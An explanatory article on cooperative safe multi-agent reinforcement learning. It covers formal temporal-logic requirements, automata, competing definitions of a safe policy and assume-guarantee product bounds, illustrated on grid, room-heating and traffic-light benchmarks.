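# Grid worlds, traffic signals and shared-room heating as tests of cooperative safe reinforcement learning

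## Cooperative reinforcement learning under a formal safety requirement

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that have earned more. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning extends this to several programs, called agents, that act at the same time and share a goal, such as warehouse robots, traffic lights along a street or heaters in one building. These systems usually have limits that no gain in reward should override. For example, robots must not collide, and a queue at one junction must not block the next. Researchers who work on these limits write them as a formal requirement, exact enough for a computer to check any run of the system against it, and then train the agents to meet it.

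Much of this work is done in simulation, on small tasks. In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023) used three of these tasks. Each *agent* in them is one decision-maker (a robot, a heater or a traffic light).

The smallest test is a grid world three cells wide and four cells tall. Two agents start in the middle of the top and bottom rows and have to swap places without colliding. Every move succeeds, so a fixed plan for the pair either always works or always fails. The agents learned a plan in which one goes around by the left edge and the other by the right.

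In the heating task, sixteen rooms form a ring, and each has its own heater. Heat passes between adjacent rooms and leaks outdoors, so each heater also warms the neighbouring rooms. Each room must stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 time steps and be between 21 and 22 degrees at least once during that time.

The traffic task has nine junctions in a three-by-three block, each with a light that an agent controls. The state of each junction depends on conditions at the junctions next to it. The requirement is that no light ever has more than 20 cars waiting behind it during 100 time steps. An agent observes only whether each neighbouring queue is below 10 cars, between 10 and 20, or above 20.

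These tasks take little compute. Training on a laptop took ten minutes for the grid, ten for the rooms and a hundred for the traffic lights, partly because the rooms are interchangeable, as are the junctions, so one learned rule can serve every room and another every junction. A traffic-light controller that keeps every simulated queue under the limit has clearly learned something, but what this shows about safety depends partly on how closely the simulator resembles a street. It also depends on how the requirement defines "safe", which is easier to overlook.

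### Policies and Markov games

The standard model for a single learner is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. For one traffic light, the state might be the queue lengths and the current colour, and the actions "keep" and "switch". The next state is uncertain because cars arrive at random. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there.

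A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes, either deterministically or at random ("switch with probability 0.3"). A policy's expected return is the expected sum of future rewards when the agent follows it. Most methods multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more than later ones.

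How does a program find a good policy without knowing the probabilities? One of the oldest answers is Q-learning, from Watkins's 1989 thesis. The learner keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$. The number estimates the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the learner sees a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, and adjusts the entry:

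$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

With a step size of $\alpha = 0.1$, a discount factor of 0.9 and a current entry of 0.5, an action that earns nothing at once but leads to a state whose best entry is 1 gets the new value $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.54$. Repeated updates spread the value of a distant reward back through the table one step at a time, and the policy picks the action with the highest entry. The table converges to the true values if the rewards are bounded, the learner keeps visiting every state-action pair, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Kazemi and colleagues use a variant that assumes the worst about the neighbours' behaviour, and the same convergence theorem holds for it. For the rooms and the traffic lights, however, they replaced the table with a neural network, which the theorem does not cover.

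A *Markov game* has several agents that act at once. The current state and all the agents' actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and this rule is fixed. If the agents choose separately, the probability of a joint action $(a^1,\dots,a^n)$ is the product $\prod_i \pi^i(a^i \mid s)$ of the individual probabilities. The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires each agent to face fixed transition probabilities. If an agent treats the others as part of its environment, those probabilities change whenever the others learn, so the theorem no longer applies.

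The game is *cooperative* when all agents share the same reward function, as *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* (2026) defines it. Other papers give each agent its own reward and judge the team by the total. In the three tasks above, the shared goal is for every agent's part of the requirement to hold, and there is no competing reward for short journeys or low heating bills.

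Agents that share a reward can still fail to coordinate well. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and the team receives a reward of 10 if both keep left, 6 if both keep right and 0 if they choose differently. When both keep right, neither robot can raise the reward by changing only its own choice, so learning can settle there. Safety also depends on the agents' combined choices. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two cars that each decide to cross an unprotected junction, unaware of each other. Either car could cross safely alone, but they crash when both cross.

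### From a requirement to an automaton

A *specification* is a requirement on behaviour over time, written as a logical formula or an automaton so that a computer can check any run against it. Each state of the simulation has a few true-or-false labels, such as "the queue is at most 20", and the specification refers only to those labels.

Formal requirements are usually written in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. LTL adds operators about time to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. Two of these operators, "next" and "until", are enough to define the others. "Eventually $\varphi$" means "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" means "not eventually not $\varphi$". Pnueli's logic describes runs that never end. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi introduced a version for finite runs with the same syntax, which fits tasks with a fixed length,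 as *DeepDFA* (2026) notes.

Two bounded operators do nearly all the work in the three tasks. $\Box^n \varphi$, "always for $n$ steps", holds when no state that violates $\varphi$ occurs within $n$ steps. $\Diamond^n \varphi$, "eventually within $n$ steps", holds when at least one state that satisfies $\varphi$ occurs within $n$ steps. Write $T$ for a room's temperature, and the heating requirement becomes

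$$\Box^{40}\,(T \in [17,23]) \;\wedge\; \Diamond^{40}\,(T \in [21,22]).$$

Each traffic light has the requirement $\Box^{100}(\text{queue} \le 20)$, and the requirement for the whole network joins the nine of them with "and".

Translating the formula into a *deterministic finite automaton* makes it possible to check a run mechanically. The automaton has a finite set of states, including a starting state and one or more accepting states, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the label just read. Every finite-run LTL formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it, and *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) starts from this fact.

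Take "the queue stays at or below 20 for three steps", and let three steps mean three readings of the queue. The automaton has to count good readings and to register a bad one, which takes five states:

| State | Meaning | Next state if queue ≤ 20 | Next state if queue > 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | nothing read yet | $q_1$ | fail |
| $q_1$ | one good reading | $q_2$ | fail |
| $q_2$ | two good readings | done | fail |
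| done (accepting) | three good readings | done | done |
| fail | a reading broke the limit | fail | fail |

Given the readings 12, 18 and 20, the automaton moves from $q_0$ to $q_1$, then to $q_2$, then to "done", and accepts. The last reading counts as good because the limit is "at or below" 20. A fourth reading of 35 would change nothing, since the requirement has already been met. Given the readings 15, 21 and 9, the automaton moves from $q_0$ to $q_1$, then to "fail". It stays there even though the queue shrinks to 9, because no later reading can undo the second one.

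An automaton for "eventually within three steps" has the same structure, but one good reading leads straight to "done" and only a third miss leads to "fail". The heating requirement needs both counters at once, plus a record of whether the temperature has entered the 21–22 band yet.

The traffic requirement, with its 100 steps, needs an automaton of 102 states, which a computer handles easily. In the worst case, though, the translation produces an automaton doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) reports. The simple "always" and "eventually" patterns of these tasks are therefore also convenient because they help keep the automata small.

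A yes-or-no result doesn't show how far a queue exceeded the limit, so queues of 21 and 200 both send the automaton to "fail". Some researchers prefer *signal temporal logic*, a relative of LTL that keeps this margin. For an "always" requirement, the margin is the smallest distance below the limit at any step, so the run 15, 21, 9 scores −1 and the run 15, 200, 9 scores −180. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) train cooperating agents on this kind of score because a learner can tell from it whether a failure was a near miss.

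An automaton lets a reinforcement learner use a logical requirement as a reward. The automaton runs alongside the simulation, and the learner's state combines the states of both. The learner receives a reward of 1 when the automaton first reaches "done" and 0 at every other step. The expected total reward, without discounting, is then exactly the *satisfaction probability*, the probability that a run under the given policies meets the specification. The combined state also lets the policy account for the time remaining, which matters because the best action with one step left may differ from the best action with ninety left.

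Kazemi and colleagues train each agent on an assume-guarantee contract, under which it must meet its own requirement provided its neighbours meet theirs. They combine the results into a lower bound on the whole network's satisfaction probability, rather than maximising that probability directly, and then estimate its actual value from repeated simulated runs.

### Safety properties and reachability properties

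An "always" requirement, such as "the two agents always occupy different cells", is a *safety property*. A run violates it through some finite beginning, called a "bad prefix", after which nothing can undo the violation. The reading of 21 mentioned above completes a bad prefix. An "eventually" requirement, such as "each agent reaches its target", is a *reachability property*. A finite beginning can be enough to show that a run has satisfied it, but if there is no deadline, no finite beginning can show that the run has failed.

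With a deadline, an "eventually" requirement is also a safety property by the strict definition. "Reaches its target within ten steps" has bad prefixes, namely any ten steps without an arrival. In practice it still differs from an "always" requirement because it can fail only when time runs out, whereas an "always" requirement can fail at the first step. An agent can also often satisfy an "always" requirement by doing nothing.

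Two of the three tasks combine an "always" requirement with a requirement that something eventually happen, so a low score on them can have different causes. Grid agents that never move never collide, but they score zero. A room that stays at 19 degrees for 40 steps never leaves its permitted range, but the run counts as a failure because the temperature never visited the 21–22 band. A low satisfaction probability on the heating task therefore does not necessarily mean that anything dangerous happened. But any run that meets the whole formula also meets its "always" half, so a satisfaction probability of 0.9 means that the room stayed within range in at least 90% of runs. The traffic task has only an "always" requirement.

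### Three meanings of a safe policy

A random system can satisfy the same formula on some runs and violate it on others, so the safety requirement must also define which policies count as safe. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found seven common ways to write the constraint. For cooperative agents, the main choice is between three standards.

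The strictest requirement is that no run may violate the formula. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a joint policy as safe if every run it can generate, however improbable, satisfies the specification. They enforce this with shields, components that block an action when it could lead to a violation. For a safety property in a finite game, this zero-violation standard is equivalent to satisfaction with probability 1, because any bad prefix that can occur has a positive probability. The two standards differ for reachability. An agent that waits for a coin to land heads will succeed with probability 1, but it fails the zero-violation standard because an endless run of tails is possible.

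A probabilistic standard asks that the formula hold with at least a stated probability:

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\varphi) \ge p.$$

Kazemi and colleagues address this problem. In robotics the same idea usually appears as a *chance constraint*. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) require a robot to stay in a safe set of states for a whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the failure rate the designer will tolerate.

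The expected-cost standard does without a formula. It adds to the Markov game a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ for each state $s$ and joint action $a$, and a budget $d$. The result is a *constrained Markov game*, in which the team has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

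where $r$ is the shared reward and $H$ the length of an episode. Zheng and colleagues use one cost for the whole team. Gu and colleagues give each agent its own costs and its own budgets.

The popularity of this version has a lot to do with convenience. Cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so a learner can maximise $r - \lambda c$ with ordinary methods and raise the penalty weight $\lambda$ whenever the average cost exceeds the budget. But a budget on an average is a weak promise about any particular run. Consider a traffic light over 100 steps, with a cost of 1 for every step on which its queue exceeds 20, no discounting and a budget of $d = 1$. Set the probabilistic standard at $p = 0.95$. Here are three invented policies:

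| Policy | Runs that satisfy the formula | Expected cost | No violations? | Probability ≥ 0.95? | Expected cost ≤ 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare jam: 2% of runs have a 40-step jam | 98% | 0.8 | no | yes | yes |
| Constant slip: every run has one step with 21 cars | 0% | 1.0 | no | no | yes |
| Less rare jam: 3% of runs have a 40-step jam | 97% | 1.2 | no | yes | no |

The constant-slip policy stays within the cost budget and violates the formula on every single run. The less rare jam breaks the budget and satisfies the formula 97% of the time. So neither of the two weaker standards implies the other, at least with these numbers. (Whether one brief slip per run is really worse than an occasional long jam is a fair question, and somebody who cares about total delay might well prefer the budget. It is just a different question from whether the formula holds.)

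A small enough budget does restore a link. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, and with a cost of 1 per violation that sum is the expected cost:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{any violation}) \;\le\; \sum_t \mathbb{P}(\text{violation at step } t) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of violations}].$$

Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that an expected-cost constraint can serve as a conservative substitute for a probabilistic one. If $d = 0.05$, the formula holds with probability at least 0.95. However, the constraint can be much stricter than necessary. The rare-jam policy satisfies the formula 98% of the time, but its expected cost of 0.8 is sixteen times the new budget.

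Discounting also breaks the link, which is easy to miss because discounting is part of the standard definition. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a violation at step 80 adds only $0.95^{80}$, or about 0.017, to the discounted cost. A policy that violates the formula at step 80 of every run would therefore meet a budget of 0.05. Zheng and colleagues drop the discount from their shared cost so that a violation counts the same whenever it occurs.

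*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy problem that clearly shows how much the choice of standard changes the behaviour of a learned policy. At each step the agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If damage may never exceed 5 on any run, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If damage may not exceed 5 on average, which is the expected-cost standard, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at each step is also optimal, with the same average reward and damage. But about a third of its runs exceed 5, and roughly one in eighteen exceeds 15. Unlike the second policy, the first has to keep count of the damage so far, much as the states $q_1$ and $q_2$ above keep count of good readings.

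The gap also appears in larger experiments. Gu and colleagues proved that their idealised algorithm keeps every agent's expected cost within its limit at every stage of training. Zheng and colleagues tested the practical version, MACPO, on a task in which four agents move through gaps between obstacles and must never lose radio contact. The MACPO agents kept contact throughout in 31% of test episodes, compared with 55% for agents trained with Zheng and colleagues' own constrained method and under 1% for agents trained on reward alone. These results do not contradict the theorem, which concerns averages and assumes exact quantities that the practical algorithm has to estimate from samples. Still, a reader who saw "satisfies safety constraints at every iteration" in an abstract would probably not expect violations in about two-thirds of episodes.

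Some papers give a second probability that is easy to mistake for the satisfaction probability. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a theorem under which every policy chosen during learning meets its constraint with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. This probability is over the randomness in the learning process. The constraint limits only the expected cost, so a policy that meets it may still exceed the budget in many individual episodes.

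Some methods aim to meet the safety standard only once training has finished, and others during training as well. The difference has no practical consequence in a simulator, because simulated collisions hurt nobody. Kazemi and colleagues therefore report satisfaction probabilities for policies at successive points of training, and in the grid task the untrained policy fails outright.

Those scores belong to the probabilistic standard. They measure how often the trained agents satisfy the formula in the simulator, but they do not rule out a bad run or show what would happen outside the simulator. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) examines whether a constraint that agents meet in a learned model of their world also holds in the real system. Its method partly addresses this problem by setting the penalty on cost from measurements in the real system rather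 than the model's predictions. The grid, the ring of rooms and the block of junctions exist only in simulation, so there is no real system to measure.

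## Splitting one requirement among neighbouring agents

In the heating and traffic tasks, each room or junction depends directly only on its neighbours. A heater on the far side of the ring affects a room eventually, but only through all the rooms in between. Kazemi and colleagues describe such a system as a network of components. Each component moves at random to its next state, with probabilities that depend on its own state, its agent's action and its neighbours' current states. The requirement splits up too, into one part for each component. (The grid fits the pattern less neatly, because a collision involves both agents.)

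This structure suggests training each agent separately on its own part of the requirement, but no agent fully controls whether its part is met. For example, a heater cannot keep its room below 23 degrees if the rooms on both sides are at 40.

### The cost of a central controller

The alternative is a single controller that sees every room and sets every heater. If it distinguishes ten temperatures per room, sixteen rooms have $10^{16}$ joint states, and each further room multiplies that number by ten. Lavaei, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning for Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems*, compared the two approaches for a ring of twenty rooms. Training one heater against its neighbours involved 630,000 combinations of states and inputs. A central controller with the same rounding error would have involved about $2.2 \times 10^{35}$, even though it needed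 only nine temperatures per room and the separate heaters used a thousand.

A central controller also needs a report from every room at every step. Splitting its policy among the heaters afterwards doesn't remove this need, because each heater's share generally still depends on the state of the whole ring.

One could instead look for the best policies that use only local information, but Kazemi and colleagues cite results showing that this is hard. With full information, an optimal policy can be computed in time polynomial in the number of joint states, which is itself exponential in the number of rooms. With limited information, the problem is undecidable for requirements without a time limit, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. With a fixed time limit, it is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known efficient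 algorithm.

*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) studies a single controller with a partial view of the state. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a controller can meet a requirement with probability at least, say, 0.9, even if the controller has only finite memory. This limit also applies to teams, since a single controller is a team of one. An algorithm can decide whether a controller with finite memory can meet the requirement with probability 1, but it takes exponential time.

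*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that the control problem for teams with a fixed time limit is complete for nondeterministic exponential time once two agents have separate observations, a stronger result than NP-hardness. No polynomial-time algorithm therefore exists, and any exact algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies easier classes, for instance some in which the agents do not affect one another's transitions, as heaters in adjacent rooms do. In every class studied there, letting the agents communicate left the worst-case complexity unchanged.

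These results explain why Kazemi and colleagues looked for policies with a provable minimum performance instead of trying to find the best ones. The results are all worst-case, so they don't show that any particular ring of sixteen rooms is hard to control.

### Circular promises

This approach starts with the assume-guarantee contract, which binds an agent only when its neighbours meet a certain condition. Every traffic-light agent can therefore fulfil its contract without any queue staying short. If all nine queues stand at 30 cars, for example, every agent has still fulfilled its contract, because the condition on the neighbours never held.

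This problem is as old as assume-guarantee reasoning, which Misra and Chandy introduced in 1981 and Jones in 1983 to verify programs that run side by side, as Rushby (2001) recounts in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*. Rushby gives a minimal case in which the method fails. Two variables, $x$ and $y$, start at 0. One program waits until $y = 1$ and then sets $x$ to 1, while the other waits until $x = 1$ and then sets $y$ to 1. Both contracts hold, because $x$ eventually becomes 1 if $y$ does, and vice versa, but both programs wait for ever.

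One simple way to avoid circular reasoning is to put the components in order and let each rely only on guarantees from those before it. In a ring of rooms, however, the first room would have no guarantee from either neighbour. Rushby argues that circular dependence is often a real feature of a system that a proof rule has to accommodate. In one computer architecture for safety-critical control, clock synchronisation depends on knowing which processors are working, and knowing that depends on synchronised clocks. The dependence is no longer circular when time is taken into account, because synchronisation in one round depends on which processors were known to be working in the previous round.

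The same idea repairs the contracts for the traffic lights. It needs two conditions:

1. Every queue starts within its limit.
2. If a queue and its neighbours are within their limits at step $t$, its agent keeps it within its limit at step $t+1$.

Suppose some queue still exceeds 20 cars, and consider the first step at which any queue in the network does so. Every queue was within its limit one step earlier, so by the second condition every queue must also be within its limit at this step, which is a contradiction. The nine queues at 30 cars are no longer a counterexample because they violate the first condition.

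According to *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), Misra and Chandy used induction over time in a 1981 paper, and later researchers applied the technique to hardware. In Ken McMillan's version, a proof about one component at time $t$ can assume its neighbour's property only up to time $t-1$. Rushby confirmed with a theorem prover that McMillan's rule is sound.

The argument needs an earliest violation, which a promise that something will happen "eventually", with no deadline, does not have. If the two waiting programs get a deadline of ten steps, there is an earliest violation, but the first program no longer fulfils its contract, because $y$ can still be 0 at step 9 without having missed its deadline, and then $x$ is still 0 at step 10. So the rule gives no false proof. The heating requirement also has a deadline. McMillan extended the rule to some promises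 without a deadline in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999). He used the extension to prove that every instruction in a processor eventually finishes, although instructions wait for one another's results. The proof works because an instruction waits only for results from instructions that entered the processor earlier.

*On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2000) shows that several sound circular rules are incomplete, meaning that some systems meet their requirement but the rule cannot prove it. The paper also presents a rule without this gap. Adalat and colleagues instead handle the circularity by certifying all the agents' promises in one joint calculation before any agent relies on them.

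### The local game

Kazemi and colleagues carry the induction over from certainties to probabilities, and from "always" to any requirement that a finite automaton can check. Each agent plays a game against an imaginary opponent who controls its neighbours. The opponent wants the agent to fail but has to respect the neighbours' promises. With two components, every step of agent 1's game has three moves:

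1. The opponent chooses a label for the neighbour, such as "10 to 20 cars", from those that the neighbour's automaton still permits.
2. The agent sees this label and chooses its action.
3. The opponent chooses the neighbour's exact state, which can be any state with that label. Agent 1's component then moves at random to its next state.

An invented example shows the effect of the order of moves. A traffic light can keep its colour or switch, and only the next reading of its queue still matters. The last two columns of the table give the probability that this reading is within the limit.

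| Neighbour's label | Neighbour's exact queue | Keep | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| under 10 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 10 to 20 | 12 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 10 to 20 | 19 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

If the label is "under 10", keeping guarantees only 0.90 and switching guarantees 0.96, so the agent switches. If the label is "10 to 20", keeping guarantees 0.93 and switching guarantees 0.85, so the agent keeps. The opponent therefore chooses "10 to 20", and the value of the game is 0.93. An agent that couldn't see the label would have to choose one action for all four rows, and its best choice would be to keep, which guarantees 0.90. Kazemi and colleagues prove that, in general, their bound for agents that receive their neighbours' labels is at least as good as their bound for agents that receive nothing.

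For longer games, the value follows from a recursion. Let $s_1$ be the state of agent 1's component, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the current states of the two automata. Write $v^1_n(s_1,q_1,q_2)$ for the success probability that the agent can guarantee with $n$ steps left. Then

$$v^1_{n+1}(s_1,q_1,q_2) = \min_{\ell \in \Lambda(q_2)} \; \max_{a_1} \; \min_{s_2 :\, L_2(s_2)=\ell} \; \sum_{s_1'} P_1(s_1' \mid s_1,a_1,s_2)\, v^1_n(s_1',q_1',q_2').$$

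The minimum, maximum and minimum correspond to the three moves, in order. The set $\Lambda(q_2)$ contains the labels for which the neighbour's automaton has a transition out of $q_2$, $L_2(s_2)$ is the label of state $s_2$, and the sum averages over agent 1's possible next states. The automata move to $q_1'$ and $q_2'$ when they read the current labels. The value is 1 once both automata have accepted, and 0 if time runs out first. It must also be 0 if agent 1's automaton has no transition for agent 1's current label, because the agent has then broken its promise.

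In practice the probabilities $P_1$ are unknown, so the agent must learn the values from simulated play. Kazemi and colleagues use minimax-Q learning, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994. It differs from ordinary Q-learning only in that, when the opponent moves next, the update uses the next state's smallest table entry instead of its largest. Each of the game's three moves is a separate turn, with a table entry for each choice. Discounting can't be used when learning a satisfaction probability, but Lavaei and colleagues note that the learning still converges when the game has a fixed length.

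The method requires a simulator that lets the opponent put the neighbour in any state, which is easy in software and hard with real junctions. Training must also run long enough for the opponent to find the agent's weak points, or the learned value can be too high. Lavaei and colleagues measured a similar effect in a ring of seven road segments. One segment's success probability against its opponent was 0.9989, estimated from a million simulated runs. Against the worst possible opponent, computed exactly from the known model, it was 0.9968, which means almost three times as many failures.

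### From local values to a bound on the network

The main theorem of Kazemi and colleagues combines the two local values into a statement about the complete system. Let $v_n$ be the probability that both requirements are met within $n$ steps when each agent follows the policy from its own game. Then

$$v_n(s_1,s_2,q_1,q_2) \;\ge\; v^1_n(s_1,q_1,q_2)\cdot v^2_n(s_2,q_1,q_2).$$

With $N$ components, the satisfaction probability of the network is at least the product of all $N$ local values.

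The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, both sides are 1 if both automata have accepted and 0 otherwise. Assume the inequality holds with $n$ steps left, and add one more. Once the current states and actions are fixed, the two components move independently, so the average of the product of the next local values equals the product of their averages. Each average still depends on the neighbour's exact state, which the agent doesn't know. Replacing that state with the worst one that has the same label, and then replacing the label with the worst permitted one, cannot raise the result. This gives the product of the two local values with $n+1$ steps left.

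This also resolves the circularity. Agent 1's value is not informative about runs in which its neighbour breaks a promise, but in those runs the neighbour's own value drops to 0. The product is then also 0, which cannot exceed any probability.

Kazemi and colleagues restate the bound in terms of contracts. On this reading, the first factor is agent 1's success probability against the worst run of its neighbour that satisfies the neighbour's requirement. This is correct only if the neighbour can choose each step of its run in response to agent 1. Suppose agent 1 tosses a coin, agent 2 copies the result one step later, and agent 1 fails whenever the copy matches the coin. Agent 2 has no requirement of its own. Agent 1 succeeds half the time against any run of agent 2 that is fixed in advance, but in the actual system it always fails. The opponent in the recursion chooses its move after seeing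 the result of the toss, so the recursion gives the correct value of 0.

Because the bound is the product of the local values, it can be low when there are many agents, even if each local value is high. The table shows the bound when every local value is 0.99, and the local value that each of $N$ agents needs for a bound of 0.95, which is $0.95^{1/N}$.

| Agents | Bound if every local value is 0.99 | Local value needed for a bound of 0.95 | Failures allowed per agent |
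|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.9943 | 0.57% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.9968 | 0.32% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.9995 | 0.05% |

As a rule of thumb, the agents share the permitted 5% of failures equally. For a network of 100 junctions, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of a run without failure is at least 0.37. The true probability could be close to 0.99 if the failures of different agents tend to occur in the same runs.

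Lavaei and colleagues, who proved an earlier version of the product bound, warn that multiplying the local probabilities makes the result conservative. Their own figures suggest that the degree of conservatism varies a lot. In their ring of twenty rooms, each room's worst-case success probability was 0.999943. Twenty such values multiply to 0.9989, which matches the success rate in a million simulated runs of the whole ring. Multiplication therefore lowered the bound very little, presumably because little heat passed between the rooms and a hostile neighbour could do little harm. The reported bound is only 0.903 because they round continuous temperatures to a grid and subtract 0.096 to allow for the error. In the ring of seven road segments, where traffic flows directly from one segment into the next, the product was 0.978 and nearly every simulated run succeeded. The rounding allowance lowered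 that bound further, to 0.932.

One can also add failure probabilities instead of multiplying success probabilities. Kalagarla, Low and colleagues (2024) do this for two agents in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*. If one agent fails at most 2% of the time and the other at most 3%, the pair fails at most 5% of the time, however the failures are related. For nine agents that each fail at most 1% of the time, this gives a joint success probability of at least 0.91, almost the same as the product, but for a hundred such agents the lower bound is 0. Their two agents are an easier case because only a shared reward connects them. Neither affects the other's transitions, so each agent's failure probability is the same whatever the other does. When rooms share walls, the local probabilities must hold while the neighbours are also learning and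 acting, and the game against the opponent establishes this.

A bound can also be low because the promises are too loose. A junction might easily cope with neighbours that usually have five cars waiting, but not with four neighbours that all have 20. The promise "at most 20" allows the opponent to choose 20 for all four. The designer could make every agent promise "at most 15" instead. This is harder to keep, but each agent then faces a weaker opponent, and the product bound for the stricter promises is also valid for the original requirement. Agents can also make different promises from one another, as long as whatever each agent assumes follows from what the others guarantee. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2024) includes this condition in its definition of a contract.

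### Conditions the bound depends on

The opponent may choose only labels for which the neighbour's automaton has a transition. This rule is the only assumption about the neighbour, so the way the automaton is drawn matters a great deal. If the neighbour's automaton has a "fail" state, like the queue automaton described earlier, the opponent can send it there at once. The neighbour's automaton then never accepts, and the agent's value is 0 whatever it does, so the bound is true but useless. To express the intended assumption, the designer has to delete every transition into a state from which the automaton can no longer accept.

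Kazemi and colleagues do not state this explicitly. Their formal definition gives an automaton a transition for every label in every state, so the assumption, read literally, excludes nothing. Their formula for the permitted labels makes sense only if some transitions are missing. This is easy to get wrong because a common convention in verification is the opposite. In *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), for example, every missing transition becomes a transition to an error state.

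Deleting transitions is not enough if a neighbour promises that something will eventually happen but sets no deadline, because the opponent can postpone the event for ever without choosing a forbidden label. The value is then again 0. With a deadline, the automaton counts the steps, and if the event hasn't happened before the last one, only the promised label remains. For example, if a neighbouring room hasn't yet been between 21 and 22 degrees as promised, the opponent has to choose a temperature in that range at the final reading.

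If the opponent can never choose "more than 20 cars", the agent gets no practice with such a neighbour, a side effect the theorem doesn't cover. When one junction in a real network exceeds its limit, the policies next to it haven't been trained for that situation. What they do next doesn't affect the satisfaction probability, because the run has already failed.

The agent must also see the correct label. If a faulty sensor in the traffic-light example reports a neighbour's 19 cars as "under 10", the agent switches, and its success probability is 0.85 instead of the guaranteed 0.93.

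If only labels constrain the opponent, it can move a neighbour's queue from 0 to 20 cars and back to 0 in successive steps, which could not happen on a real street. To limit such moves, Kazemi and colleagues let each agent use a coarse model of its neighbours, which lists the possible moves between groups of states. The model must contain every move the real neighbour can make. It may also contain impossible moves, which only lower the bound. But if the model allows at most five new cars per step and eight can arrive together, the opponent cannot add eight, so the local value may be too high and the product may exceed the true satisfaction probability.

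The proof also relies on the components moving independently once their states and actions are fixed. Road traffic can easily violate this. Suppose that two junctions each have 20 cars waiting, which is their limit, and that a car leaving a third junction is equally likely to turn towards either. Exactly one queue will then exceed the limit. Each junction succeeds with probability 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but the probability that both succeed is 0. A modeller can fix this by making the car's turning lane part of the third junction's state. Each agent's opponent can then send the car to that agent's junction, so both local values fall to 0 and the bound is correct again. A shared influence such as a cold spell matters less, because it tends to make rooms fail in the same runs, and the true probability that all rooms succeed is then higher than the product.

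### Training one agent and copying it

Because the rooms are interchangeable, all sixteen local games are identical. Kazemi and colleagues therefore trained a policy on a group of three rooms and copied it to the entire ring. They treated the junctions similarly. In the grid task, turning the grid upside down makes one agent's task the other's, so they derived the second agent's policy from the first's.

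Training takes as long for a thousand rooms as for sixteen, but the guarantee weakens as rooms are added. With a local value of 0.99, the bound for a thousand rooms is about 0.00004. The short training times therefore show that the method can produce policies for a large network, but not that it can produce a useful guarantee for one.

Copying also gives all the agents the same faults, so a policy that handles some temperature badly does so in every room. The theorem accounts for this because the fault lowers each of the sixteen local values, but a test on one or two rooms could miss a fault that appears only in rare states.

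Copying a policy between agents is justified only if their local games are the same. The games are the same in a ring of rooms, although rooms that start at different temperatures have different local values under the same policy. A three-by-three block of junctions is less regular, because the middle junction has four neighbours in the block, those in the middle of each side have three, and those at the corners have two. A single policy can fit all nine only if traffic entering from outside behaves like traffic from the missing neighbours, or if the training covers the differences.

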